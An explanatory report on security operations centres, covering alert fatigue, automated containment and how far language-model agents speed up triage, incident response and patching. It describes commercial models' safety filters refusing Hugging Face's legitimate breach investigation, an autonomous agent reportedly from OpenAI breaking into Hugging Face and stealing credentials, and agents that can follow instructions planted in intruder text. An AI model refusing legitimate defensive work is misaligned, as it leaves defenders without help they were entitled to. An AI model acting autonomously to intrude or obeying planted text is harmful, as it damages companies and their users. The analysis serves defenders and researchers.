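### Why so few alerts are real

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls this a main cause of alert fatigue, the state in which overloaded analysts start to miss real attacks. Suppose a network produces a million events a day, ten of them malicious, and a detector flags 99 per cent of malicious events and 1 per cent of harmless ones:

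- real alerts: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10
- false alerts: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alert in a thousand is real, although the detector judges 99 per cent of events correctly.

The Illinois figures are more extreme. From December 2020 to July 2022, the centre's network monitoring raised about 25,000 alerts a day:

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 27% |
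| Legitimate activity that matched a rule | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

The top row covers 1,114 alerts. Nearly all probably came from the November 2021 break-in, which set off 1,101. The other successful attacks in the period set off almost none of these alerts.

False alarms set off by legitimate activity are the hardest to remove, because the rule has worked correctly. For example, a rule might flag a weak encryption key on an old machine that the centre has already disconnected from the internet and is about to retire. *99% False Positives*, a study of SOC staff by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, found that most supposed false alarms were of this kind. A more accurate detector wouldn't help, because somebody has to know about the old machine or write the exception into the rule. Analysts who work with systems like Norway's national network of intrusion sensors still rely partly on "gut feeling",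 according to NUPI's *Why AI and Automation Do Not Equal Better Security*.

The Illinois centre's automatic router handled 45 per cent of the alerts, mostly scans from outside and other activity it could confidently recognise. That left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. If all nine spent eight hours every day on nothing but alerts, they would have 19 seconds for each one. The true load was higher, because the count omits alerts from EDR and other tools, which Yang and colleagues could not access.

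Even with so many alerts, network monitoring could not have detected 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. In the 2021 case, the break-in itself set off no alert. The first alert came only because the captured server contacted 250 machines within five seconds, so a quieter intruder might have gone unnoticed. Other tools at the centre could have caught some of what the network alerts missed. The SOC discovered about two-thirds of the attacks in its 20-year record on the day they began.

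Fixed rules can also help sort alerts. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that scores each alert using simple assumptions about attacks. An alert scores higher if, for example, several different rules have recently fired on the same computer, or if its type is rare. A crashing document reader, a new user account and a large upload may each be harmless, but all three on one computer in a day are suspicious. The method needs no training data and very little computing power.

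Uetz and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen real alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one. Across eight sets of alerts, this happened on average 92 per cent of the time with the combined score and 72 per cent with severity alone. A random ranking would give 50 per cent.

That is a big improvement, but it doesn't end the overload. In one company network, a single detection tool raised 15,060 alerts in a week. If nearly all of them were false and the average result applied there, about 1,200 false alerts (8 per cent of 15,000) would rank above a typical real one, compared with about 4,200 if alerts were ranked by severity. An attack that sets off several alerts is easier to find, because the analyst needs to reach only the highest-ranked one. Most of the test data came from simulated networks, so results in real SOCs could be worse.

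### Containment without approval

Most security teams already have tools that can act automatically. In Lemon's survey, 89 per cent used EDR when responding to threats and 62 per cent used SOAR.

The SOC often has to both isolate the computer and lock the account. An intruder with a working stolen password can log in elsewhere even after the SOC cleans the laptop, and malicious code already running on a connected laptop can continue after the SOC locks the account.

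Some commercial products now combine automated analysis with scripted responses. Microsoft Defender's attack disruption feature connects alerts from several sources and contains the affected computer or account when it detects an attack in progress with high confidence. Microsoft calls the analysis AI-driven, but the action is a fixed script, the same one an analyst would start by hand. As Microsoft describes it, no language model chooses the steps.

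Microsoft published a timeline of one incident at QNET, a direct-selling company:

| Time | Event | Seconds since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | Malicious code runs and two detectors raise alerts | |
| 09:25:02 | Defender decides to isolate the computer | 102 |
| 09:25:16 | The isolation script starts | 14 |
| 09:25:28 | Isolation is complete | 12 |

The total is 128 seconds, 80 per cent of which the software spent deciding, and no analyst took part. However, this is measured from the first serious alert. A user had opened the malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attack may have begun as much as 53 minutes earlier. Microsoft also chose and timed this example itself. For attack disruption in general, Microsoft gives an average of about three minutes, citing the market research company IDC.

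Three minutes is much faster than the average breakout, but containing one computer or account doesn't always end an attack. Microsoft (2026) describes an intrusion in which attack disruption blocked some of the intruder's accounts and stopped thousands of login attempts. The intruder still held other privileged accounts, and on the fifth day used them to turn off Defender's protections and then send out ransomware, both through Group Policy, the Windows system for changing settings on many computers at once. Microsoft credits another automatic feature, predictive shielding, with stopping the ransomware.

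### Why organisations leave it off

Only 13 per cent of the organisations in Lemon's survey had fully automated their response, down from 16 per cent a year earlier. Another 66 per cent had automated some of it, and 15 per cent had automated none. Lemon thinks the decline probably reflects caution about false alarms and disruption to business. False alarms were also the most common difficulty in detecting threats, named by 73 per cent.

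Whether to isolate a computer automatically depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is real, *L* the extra loss if the company waits for a person, and *C* the cost of isolating the computer by mistake. Automatic isolation is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose waiting would cost an extra $500,000 in a real attack. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500 in lost work, the company should isolate it even if the alert has only a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. If the computer is a server and isolating it would stop a $100,000 production run, the chance would have to be at least 17 per cent.

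The laptop figure overstates how well the system would work in an office. At that threshold, the company might isolate a thousand laptops by mistake for every real attack, and staff would probably have the system turned off long before then. Microsoft holds Defender to a far stricter standard, keeping its precision at 99 per cent, so about one isolation in a hundred is a mistake. Precision does not measure how many attacks the software fails to act on.

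Hutchins wants automatic isolation only for alerts that ordinary work almost never sets off, such as those for copying passwords from a computer's memory. Their *p* is high enough to justify isolating nearly any laptop. He writes that almost every EDR product can isolate automatically by default, but organisations still send these alerts to the queue because they put uninterrupted work ahead of security. He argues that a company can always undo a mistaken isolation or lockout, but not a ransomware attack.

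His argument is weaker for essential servers. Intruders often attack domain controllers, the servers that manage logins for a whole network, but cutting one off can stop everyone from working, as Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* explains. Microsoft responded by blocking only some of the server's connections. Microsoft limits full automatic isolation to workstations and lifts the isolation after a set time.

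It is also often unclear who may order a response. Hutchins says many SOCs do not control the response themselves and have to involve other departments. In Lemon's survey, 55 per cent of respondents named coordination between teams as a difficulty in responding. Only 24 per cent of Crowley's respondents said their SOC was fully integrated with IT operations, the department that usually runs the servers. An organisation can avoid this delay by agreeing in advance which computers the SOC may isolate without asking.

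### Defences that don't depend on speed

Other measures make the intruder's next step harder or impossible, however fast the intruder is. They don't shorten any stage of the response. Instead, they lengthen the breakout, which leaves more time for everything else. Hutchins recommends four in particular:

- **Protected credentials.** Windows has a feature called Credential Guard that keeps password data in a separate area, out of reach of a program that searches the computer's ordinary memory.
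- **Different administrator passwords.** Another Windows feature, LAPS, gives each computer its own local administrator password, so one stolen password doesn't unlock the rest.
- **Separated networks.** Most office computers never need to connect directly to each other, and a firewall can stop them from doing so.
- **Limited privileges.** If administrators never log in to ordinary laptops with their most powerful accounts, an intruder on a laptop can't steal those credentials there.

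These measures work equally well against a person, a script or an agent. Hutchins says that executives often consider them slow, expensive and disruptive to introduce, and buy monitoring instead. He gives no data on how well the measures work.

The Illinois centre recorded 216 successful attacks from 2002 to early 2018, or about 13 a year, and 11 in the next four years, or fewer than 3 a year. In 2010 and 2011, the centre had introduced two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. That could plausibly explain much of the fall, because stolen logins were the most common way in. But the centre hired staff and improved its monitoring at the same time, and attackers' habits may have changed, so Yang and colleagues call the link only a correlation.

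The Code Red worm provides a cleaner measurement. Once owners had patched roughly half of the vulnerable servers, each machine it infected found new victims at only about 40 per cent of the earlier rate.

There is less evidence on agents. Safe settings helped stop the DeepSeek agent, but in the ten-hour ransomware attack, a control on code changes blocked a backdoor but not the takeover. Separately managed sections did not keep GPT-6.2 Astra out of AISI's Zero Energy range, but AISI had switched off the Windows protection for stored credentials, so the test does not show how much that protection would have slowed the agent.

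## Do language-model agents speed up defence?

In a 2026 experiment, a group of agents took an average of 12.7 seconds to decide whether a security alert needed a person's attention. An analyst might spend ten minutes on the same decision, after the alert has waited in a queue. But the decision is only one stage of a response. Somebody may still have to approve disconnecting a server, and the flaw that let the intruder in still has to be repaired.

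| Task | What an agent can shorten | What it leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Triage and investigation | the queue, searching logs, working out what happened | log delivery before the alert, approval after it |
| Containment | deciding what to isolate when no rule fits | getting permission, and the isolation itself, which already takes seconds |
| Repair of flaws | finding the cause and writing a patch | review, testing and installation |

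### How well agents judge alerts

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) reported the 12.7-second figure in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including an attack, through a SIEM whose rules raised alerts. Each agent received one alert at a time and had to search the logs before dismissing it or passing it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts in the test, 225 came from the attack.

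The researchers first tried five common ways of organising an agent, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The best design was also the simplest, with at most three searches per alert, but it still dismissed 40 per cent of the attack alerts. The design that used the most text did worst. When one agent reviewed its own verdicts, it corrected 16 wrong ones but changed 79 that had been right.

Many of the mistakes followed searches that found nothing. For example, an agent might search the wrong hour for other activity from a suspicious address, get no results and conclude that the alert was harmless. In such cases, four of the five agents dismissed at least 88 per cent of the attack alerts.

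Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, another looks for flaws in that verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third makes the final decision. AIDA missed only 7 of the 225 attack alerts and cost about 11 cents per alert. In a smaller test, the evidence-gathering agent alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system, using less than a fifth of the text. The only benefit of adding the other two agents was that false alarms fell from five to one.

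The workload that remains depends mostly on how many false alarms an agent passes on. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested a different agent on cloud activity logs. It caught 461 of 475 real attacks but also passed on 85 of 319 false alarms, or 27 per cent. AIDA passed on about 12 of 1,022, or 1.2 per cent. Suppose a company receives 4,500 alerts a day, nearly all false, and its analysts spend ten minutes on each one that reaches them:

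| | Alerts left for people | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 4,500 | 94 |
| Agent at the *SIR-Bench* rate | about 1,200 | 25 |
| Agent at AIDA's rate | about 53 | 1 |

The results in the bottom row are probably better than AIDA would achieve in a real SOC, where harmless alerts would be more varied. In AIDA's main test, 96 per cent of the harmless alerts were of just three kinds, including successful logins to a mail server.

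*SIR-Bench* compares its agent's results with general estimates that analysts under time pressure typically catch 85 to 90 per cent of real attacks and reject 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms. No analysts worked through the same cases, so the comparison is a rough guide at best.

Two better-known benchmarks measure other skills. According to Tsegai and colleagues, CyberSOCEval tests malware analysis and reasoning about threat reports, while ExCyTIn-Bench tests how well agents answer questions by searching security logs. Neither tests whether an agent can judge if an alert is worth a person's time, so a high score is only indirect evidence that a SOC would respond sooner.

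### Would rules have done as well?

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) compares an agent with fixed rules, but on only six invented alerts. The rules caught three of the four real attacks, and the agent caught all four. Average triage time was 7.5 minutes with the rules and 6 with the agent, but these times were also simulated.

Tsegai and colleagues included no rule-based rival. However, their breakdown of the alerts is detailed enough to construct one. Two of the SIEM's rules, both for requests that a web server had rejected, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no false ones. A filter that passed on everything from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have beaten AIDA:

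| | Attack alerts caught | False alarms passed on | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA | 218 of 225 | 12 | 12.7 seconds |
| Two-rule filter | 220 of 225 | none | a fraction of a second |

This filter has an unfair advantage because it was designed using the answers. On a busy public website, ordinary visitors often trigger rejected requests by following broken links, and the filter would flag every one. It would also miss an attack that did not involve the web server. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second scenario, which included password cracking and data theft, without any adjustment. That flexibility is the best argument for the agent, since its speed and accuracy in the main test are no better than a simple rule's.

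The main test also contained few alerts from the later, more dangerous part of an attack. Almost all of its 225 alerts came from an intruder looking for a way in. Only two came from an intruder gaining higher privileges, and AIDA missed one of them. Tsegai and colleagues consider two alerts too few to support a conclusion.

### Analysts with and without an agent

Most companies use these agents to help analysts, so trials with people matter at least as much as benchmarks. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the Cloud Security Alliance with Dropzone AI, which sells such an agent. They report that analysts with AI help completed investigations 45 to 61 per cent faster, and more accurately, than those who worked by hand. If "faster" means that they needed that much less time, a 75-minute investigation would take 29 to 41 minutes.

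Microsoft has tested its own products for longer. A 2024 trial of Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security staff, also found that analysts worked faster and more accurately with the assistant. In a newer trial, Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that sorts the emails employees report as suspicious. Bono recruited 167 outside analysts and divided them at random into three groups, each of which judged queues of 25 real emails:

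| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | Saw the agent's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | random | no |
| Blind | 59 | agent's suspects first | no |
| Aware | 56 | agent's suspects first | yes |

Bono's main result is that analysts with the agent would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, mostly because they would read fewer emails. In normal use, the agent closes every email it considers harmless, so an analyst would read only the 11 malicious emails of the 93 in Bono's collection. In the trial, the analysts read their whole queue, and Bono calculated afterwards how they would have done with the shorter one. On the whole queue, those who saw the agent's verdicts took only 11 per cent less time than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

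Bono attributes 83 per cent of the gain to the shorter queue. Any filter that sorted the emails equally well would have saved that time, with or without a language model. But the control group's emails were in random order, so the trial doesn't show how much better the agent is than an ordinary spam filter or a set of rules.

The 6.5-fold gain also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on these 93 emails. On larger samples, Microsoft measured the agent's accuracy at closer to 80 per cent. At that accuracy, and with 20 per cent of the emails malicious, the gain falls to 3.1-fold.

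Bono gave the aware group some false verdicts to find out how analysts respond to mistakes. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email safe, 46 per cent of these analysts missed it, compared with 17 per cent of the control group. When it wrongly called a harmless email malicious, the two groups did about equally well. So the analysts tended to trust the agent when it called an email safe, but checked its verdict when it called one malicious.

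Bono concludes that there is little point in having people check emails that an agent has cleared. Without that check, however, an agent with 80 per cent accuracy would close one malicious email in five before anyone had read it. Under those assumptions, the agent and analysts together caught 70 per cent of the malicious emails, compared with 79 per cent for the control group, though the trial was too small to rule out chance.

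Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, uses the 2023 3CX breach to argue that agents need stronger evidence before they close alerts. Attackers hid malware in the official version of 3CX's telephone software. An agent that checked where the suspicious program came from would have found a legitimate supplier, which normally suggests a false alarm.

### Would faster triage stop an intruder?

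Hutchins argues on MalwareTech that a faster SOC achieves little if approving and carrying out the response stays slow, and that many AI products for SOCs don't address those stages. He accepts that a faster SOC would stop more attacks if it stayed as accurate.

The invented example of the stolen laptop passwords shows what difference this makes. People took 46 minutes to contain that intruder, including 20 minutes in the queue, 10 for triage and 15 for a manager's approval. With an agent as fast as AIDA, and no queue, the times become:

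| Who triages | Who approves isolation | Time to containment |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | manager | 46 minutes |
| Agent | manager | 16 minutes |
| Agent | nobody | 73 seconds |
| Nobody (EDR rule) | nobody | 35 seconds |

An agent makes a difference even if the manager is no quicker, because 16 minutes is well under the average breakout time of 29 minutes. If shutting the intruder out took half an hour after triage, as in Hutchins's example, the agent wouldn't save enough time. Ordinary work almost never resembles password theft, so the plain EDR rule works better for that than any other arrangement. An agent helps most with alerts that are too ambiguous for a company to isolate the machine at once.

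Hutchins also argues that a defender's agent has a much harder job than an attacker's. The attacker's agent has one goal and usually learns at once whether a step has worked. The defender's agent must search far more data to establish where the intruder is, what they have taken and whether containment succeeded, without interrupting the business or breaking the law. Tsegai and colleagues' results fit this well. An attacker's agent can see that a login has failed and try something else, but when a defender's agent finds nothing in a search, it may have looked in the wrong place or nothing may have happened.

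He suspects that AI companies' focus on finding flaws has made models better at attack than at defence. More work on defence might narrow that gap, he writes, but probably not enough to offset the difference in workload. He also dismisses the choice between human and AI SOCs as marketing, because he knows of no SOC provider that works entirely by hand or avoids generative AI.

The best reply is that rules can handle only situations somebody has anticipated. Many of the false alarms at the Illinois supercomputing centre, for instance, took local knowledge to recognise. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that language models can do this kind of work because they can combine information from several sources and handle signals nobody has described in advance. They cite an experimental system that roughly halved the number of alerts people had to review.

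Little field data supports the reply. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that vendors report much shorter investigations but that independent evaluations in working SOCs are scarce. Swimlane, a security vendor that sells AI for SOC work, surveyed 500 security workers in the United States and Britain in August and September 2026, according to *SOC staff generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain* (Kitson, 2026). *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the survey found AI was reducing repetitive work, although some staff feared for their careers. A study by Arctic Wolf, which sells AI for SOC work and runs SOCs for other companies, links AI to shorter response times, according to Inside IT's *KI wird im SOC zum besten Mitarbeitenden* (2026).

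Companies' use of AI also adds to the alert queue. AI-related alerts rose by 685 per cent between February and June 2026, and 94.1 per cent of them were noise, according to The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026). A SOC that buys an agent may therefore lose some of the time it saves to alerts set off by colleagues' AI tools.

### Letting an agent cut off a computer

EDR software isolates a computer in seconds, and an agent can't make that step faster. But an agent might shorten the wait for permission by establishing that an alert is probably real.

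How much it helps depends again on false alarms. Suppose one alert in a hundred about an important server is real. An agent that catches 97 per cent of real attacks and passes on 1.2 per cent of false alarms, as AIDA did, raises the probability that an alert it passes on is real to

0.01 × 0.97 ÷ (0.01 × 0.97 + 0.99 × 0.012) ≈ 45%

In the earlier example of a server that ran a $100,000 production line, letting the agent isolate the server automatically was worthwhile if the chance that an alarm was real exceeded 17 per cent. With the *SIR-Bench* agent's false-alarm rate of 27 per cent, the same calculation puts that chance below 4 per cent. A person would still have to check the alarm, so the agent would have done little to shorten the wait.

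Companies are cautious about handing over this power. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports that trust in AI still lags behind its adoption in SOCs. An October 2026 analysis on the Russian site SecurityLab recommends letting agents investigate freely within set limits, but setting much tighter limits on their power to block systems or lock out staff. It adds that SOAR is enough for repetitive incidents, and warns that an agent can't tell what data is missing. If a server has stopped sending logs, the agent can't tell whether a suspicious program on it contacted the outside world.

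Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a more gradual approach from a cyber-range exercise. The analysts at first reviewed everything the agent produced and approved every critical action. Once it had proved reliable, they let it make routine decisions alone. This would speed up containment only in routine cases after the trial period, and a rule could also handle some of those cases.

Unlike a rule, an agent can treat text written by an intruder as an instruction. An agent that can close alerts or isolate machines could then help the attacker. In factories and power stations, a wrong decision can also disrupt a physical process, so Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest using AI there to interpret alerts while operators keep control.

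### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The most detailed public case of agents used in both attack and defence is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous agent that got into the company's production systems, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) identifies the attacker as OpenAI's own models.

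| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | The agent's first recovered action, outside Hugging Face |
| Saturday 11 July | The agent enters Hugging Face's production systems |
| Monday 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off its access |
| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the whole attack lasted about four and a half days, and that the agent spent more than two of them inside Hugging Face. On the Saturday, its busiest day, the agent carried out 7,677 actions, or about one every 11 seconds. No person could keep up that rate for a day, but it is slow for an ordinary scanner.

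Hugging Face credits AI with detecting the intrusion. It uses a language model to triage its security data, and says that the link between several signals exposed the attack. Its later account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), seems less flattering. According to the summary in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the SIEM and other tools produced signals during the attack, but nothing connected them in time or made them urgent enough. The two accounts are compatible if the triage system made the connection late. The July disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert, so people outside the company can't tell how late the connection was made.

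Elastic, which sells a SIEM, says its existing rules watch for the kinds of behaviour the agent showed. That is plausible, since Hugging Face's own SIEM also raised signals. But more signals would have helped little over a weekend if none of them paged anyone. One of Hugging Face's fixes was to make sure that a serious alert pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which a simple script can do.

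The AI was more clearly useful afterwards. Hugging Face ran agents over a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions to reconstruct the timeline and list the stolen credentials. It says this took hours, when it would usually have taken days. That estimate is reasonable, although no team did the same work by hand for comparison. At one minute per action, 17,600 actions would take one person 293 hours, or about 37 working days, and a team of ten would need nearly four.

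One part of that work, figuring out how the attacker had encoded its traffic, suited a model particularly well. According to noze, Hugging Face used a model to do this and then recovered four times as many stolen secrets as a plain search of the logs had found. Ordinary code can decode the traffic once the scheme is known, but no one could have written that code before the attack because the scheme was new.

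Hugging Face writes that the agents let it "match the adversary's speed". That is fair for the analysis, but not for the whole response, which took more than two days. Some reports also gave the AI a larger role than Hugging Face did. According to Shen's headline, a Chinese model contained the attack, and Forlini writes that the model helped fend it off. Hugging Face says it used the model to analyse the logs.

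Hugging Face turned to that model, GLM-5.2, after first trying leading commercial models, which according to noze were Claude Opus and Fable. Their providers' safety filters blocked the work because investigating an attack means submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the filters couldn't distinguish a company investigating a break-in from someone planning one. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. It doesn't say how much time it lost to the refusals.

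A conventional log-analysis tool would not have refused. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, and *Be Ready Before the Attack*, by its employee Boudier (2026), explains how to prepare. The company has an interest in this advice, since its business is distributing open models. But Richard Werner of the security company Trend Micro makes a similar point in TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, warning that safety filters can deprive defenders of information when they most need it.

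Forlini reports that people now cite the case in a wider dispute over open models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warns that these models could enable devastating cyber attacks, while others say they help defenders more than attackers. One company's experience can't settle that dispute, but it does show that a defender's agent can be unavailable for reasons unrelated to its speed or ability. Hugging Face stresses that it isn't arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

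Seven weeks after Hugging Face published its account of the intrusion, Hutchins called AI defence against AI attackers a hypothesis that nobody could test until attackers adopted agents widely. The case supports his view of the main delay, which was between the first signals and somebody acting on them. An agent also did useful work that no rule could have done, by working out afterwards what the intruder had touched and which credentials the company had to replace.

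### Writing a patch and installing it

After containment, the defender still has to close the flaw. Agents have made the writing of patches very fast. In the AI Cyber Challenge final, the systems needed an average of 45 minutes for each. A user is safe only after several more stages:

T = writing + review + testing + installation

Even the contest's best systems wrote some faulty patches, so a person has to check each one. If a maintainer spent one hour checking a patch for each of the 948 flaws that OpenAI's agents found in Linux, the work would take about 24 working weeks.

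Installation is often slower still. After the Code Red outbreak, owners took 11 days to fix about half of the vulnerable servers. If half of the remaining machines are updated every 11 days, the average machine waits 11 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 16 days after the patch comes out. The table shows how long the average machine stays vulnerable from the day the developers learn of the flaw, excluding review time. The five days for writing a patch by hand is an invented figure.

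| Time to write the patch | Time for half of the machines to install it | Average time vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 11 days | 21 days |
| 45 minutes | 11 days | 16 days |
| 5 days | 1 day | 6.4 days |
| 45 minutes | 1 day | 1.5 days |

The agent alone cuts the average by about a quarter, whereas faster installation alone cuts it by more than two-thirds. Automatic updates can provide that faster installation without a language model. The agent helps much more once installation is fast, because writing the patch is then the longest stage.

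Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that attackers' speed may soon defeat defences that rely on people for analysis, and give patching as an example. But much of the delay in patching comes from scheduling rather than analysis. A company may hold back an update until the accounts department has closed the month's books, or until a factory's next planned shutdown. An agent can write extra tests and read the error messages when one fails, but it can't shorten these waits.

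Releasing patches faster than people install them can even increase the danger, because attackers can use a patch to find the flaw, as the surge in attempts to exploit PHP2Shell suggests. Giving the largest web hosts the fix first, as PHP's developers did, reduces that risk.

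## What would a fair test of speed measure?

AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy range, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt to take it over lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that these figures measure different tasks, building the test and passing it. Some news coverage compared them as if the model had done in five hours what took people five months, but neither figure shows how long a human attacker would take. The headline on Constantin's report also gives only the time of the fastest of twelve attempts, and the median attempt took almost three times as long.

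### Seven requirements

A fair test of speed would give an agent, a conventional tool and a person the same job, such as taking control of a particular server or listing every machine on a network that has a serious weakness. It would also need to meet these conditions:

- All three start with the same access and the same information.
- The clock runs from the moment they get the job until someone has confirmed the result.
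- Failed attempts count.
- False alarms count, including the time people spend ruling them out.
- All three have the same budget.
- Defences are switched on, and defenders respond.
- Each of the three makes enough attempts to show how much depends on luck.

Speed comparisons most often leave out the conventional tool. In *The Agent Behavior*, Zhang et al. (2025) timed an agent and a person on a defensive coding task. The agent took 68 seconds and the person took 615, which made the agent about nine times as fast, but they did not time an ordinary code-checking tool.

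Equal budgets matter because agents do better when they can use more computing power. AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved performance on its earlier ranges by up to 59 per cent. The meaning of "equal" is less clear when one contestant is a person. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt on Zero Energy cost $168, which pays for 2.8 hours of a professional's time at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues assumed. A test with equal money would stop the person after those 2.8 hours, while a test with equal time would let them work for 15.4 hours, at a cost of $924. Either could be reasonable, but testers need to say which they chose.

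Few tests include a defender. Many use puzzles from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, criticised these puzzles for being unrealistic and representing defensive monitoring poorly. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* adds that tests of attack alone leave out the help AI gives defenders.

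A test of an AI defender should also include a scripted one. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes an AI defender that closed ports and changed rules during an attack. A script can do both, so only a comparison with a scripted defender would show what the language model added.

Even fairly large tests leave a lot of uncertainty. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), agents attacked and defended under a 15-minute limit. After 46 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for an attacker's chance of getting into a machine ran from 17 to 43 per cent. A perfect score can also overstate a model's reliability. A model that succeeds 78 per cent of the time would win every attempt in about one in 20 tests of 12 attempts each, since 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05.

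### Hours that don't measure speed

Some of the most widely quoted figures for AI progress are in hours, but they measure how hard a task is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rates each model by its "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

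p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a human expert needs and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. Suppose *h* is three hours and *b* is 1. The model then has a 20 per cent chance on a 12-hour task and an 80 per cent chance on a 45-minute task, so its 80 per cent horizon is 45 minutes.

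The formula doesn't include the model's running time. A model with a three-hour horizon might take ten minutes or ten hours to finish a task that takes a person three hours. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. It doesn't publish exact times because they vary greatly with the company that runs the model and the software around it.

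AISI uses the same approach for cyber tasks, with an 80 per cent success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well that AISI's tasks could barely measure them. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take people 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

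Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) cites this as evidence that AI capability runs on "an entirely different clock". That fairly describes progress from one model to the next, but it doesn't mean that an attack by the newest model finishes sooner.

A result from Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, shows the difference. In tests involving ten professionals, Lyptus put the 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours with a limit of two million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus then raised the limit to ten million tokens and let GPT-5.3 Codex retry the tasks it had failed. Its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. The model was the same, and attempts that use more tokens normally take longer, so the horizon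 probably grew because the agent worked for longer. Some of the gain may also be luck, since the agent retried only the tasks it had failed.

The human times are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its cyber tasks and used estimates for the rest. It has published two estimates, 14 hours and 20 hours, of how long an expert would need for the 32-step attack on The Last Ones. *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) acknowledges that an earlier set of cyber horizons relied heavily on AI estimates of human times and on only one attempt per model at each task.

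*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on that set of tasks. It has since added tasks that should take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

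A doubling doesn't always mean the same progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 software tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

For defenders, a 50 per cent horizon may be the wrong figure. An attacker can often try again after a failure, but a company that lets an agent disconnect its servers needs the agent to be right nearly every time. METR (2026) explains that a 99 per cent horizon is hard to measure because, if faulty tasks kept every model's score at 98 per cent, every model's 99 per cent horizon would be zero.

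### Why failed attempts belong in the time

Suppose an agent keeps trying until it succeeds. Each attempt takes time *T* and succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened before. The agent needs one attempt with probability *p*, two with probability (1 − p)p, and so on, so the average number of attempts is

p + 2(1 − p)p + 3(1 − p)²p + … = 1/p

The expected time to the first success is therefore T/p. If an attempt takes three hours and *p* is 0.3:

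3 ÷ 0.3 = 10 hours

A tester who times only the agent's successful runs will report three hours. A script that always works and takes five hours would then look slower, even though the agent takes ten hours on average when its failed runs are counted.

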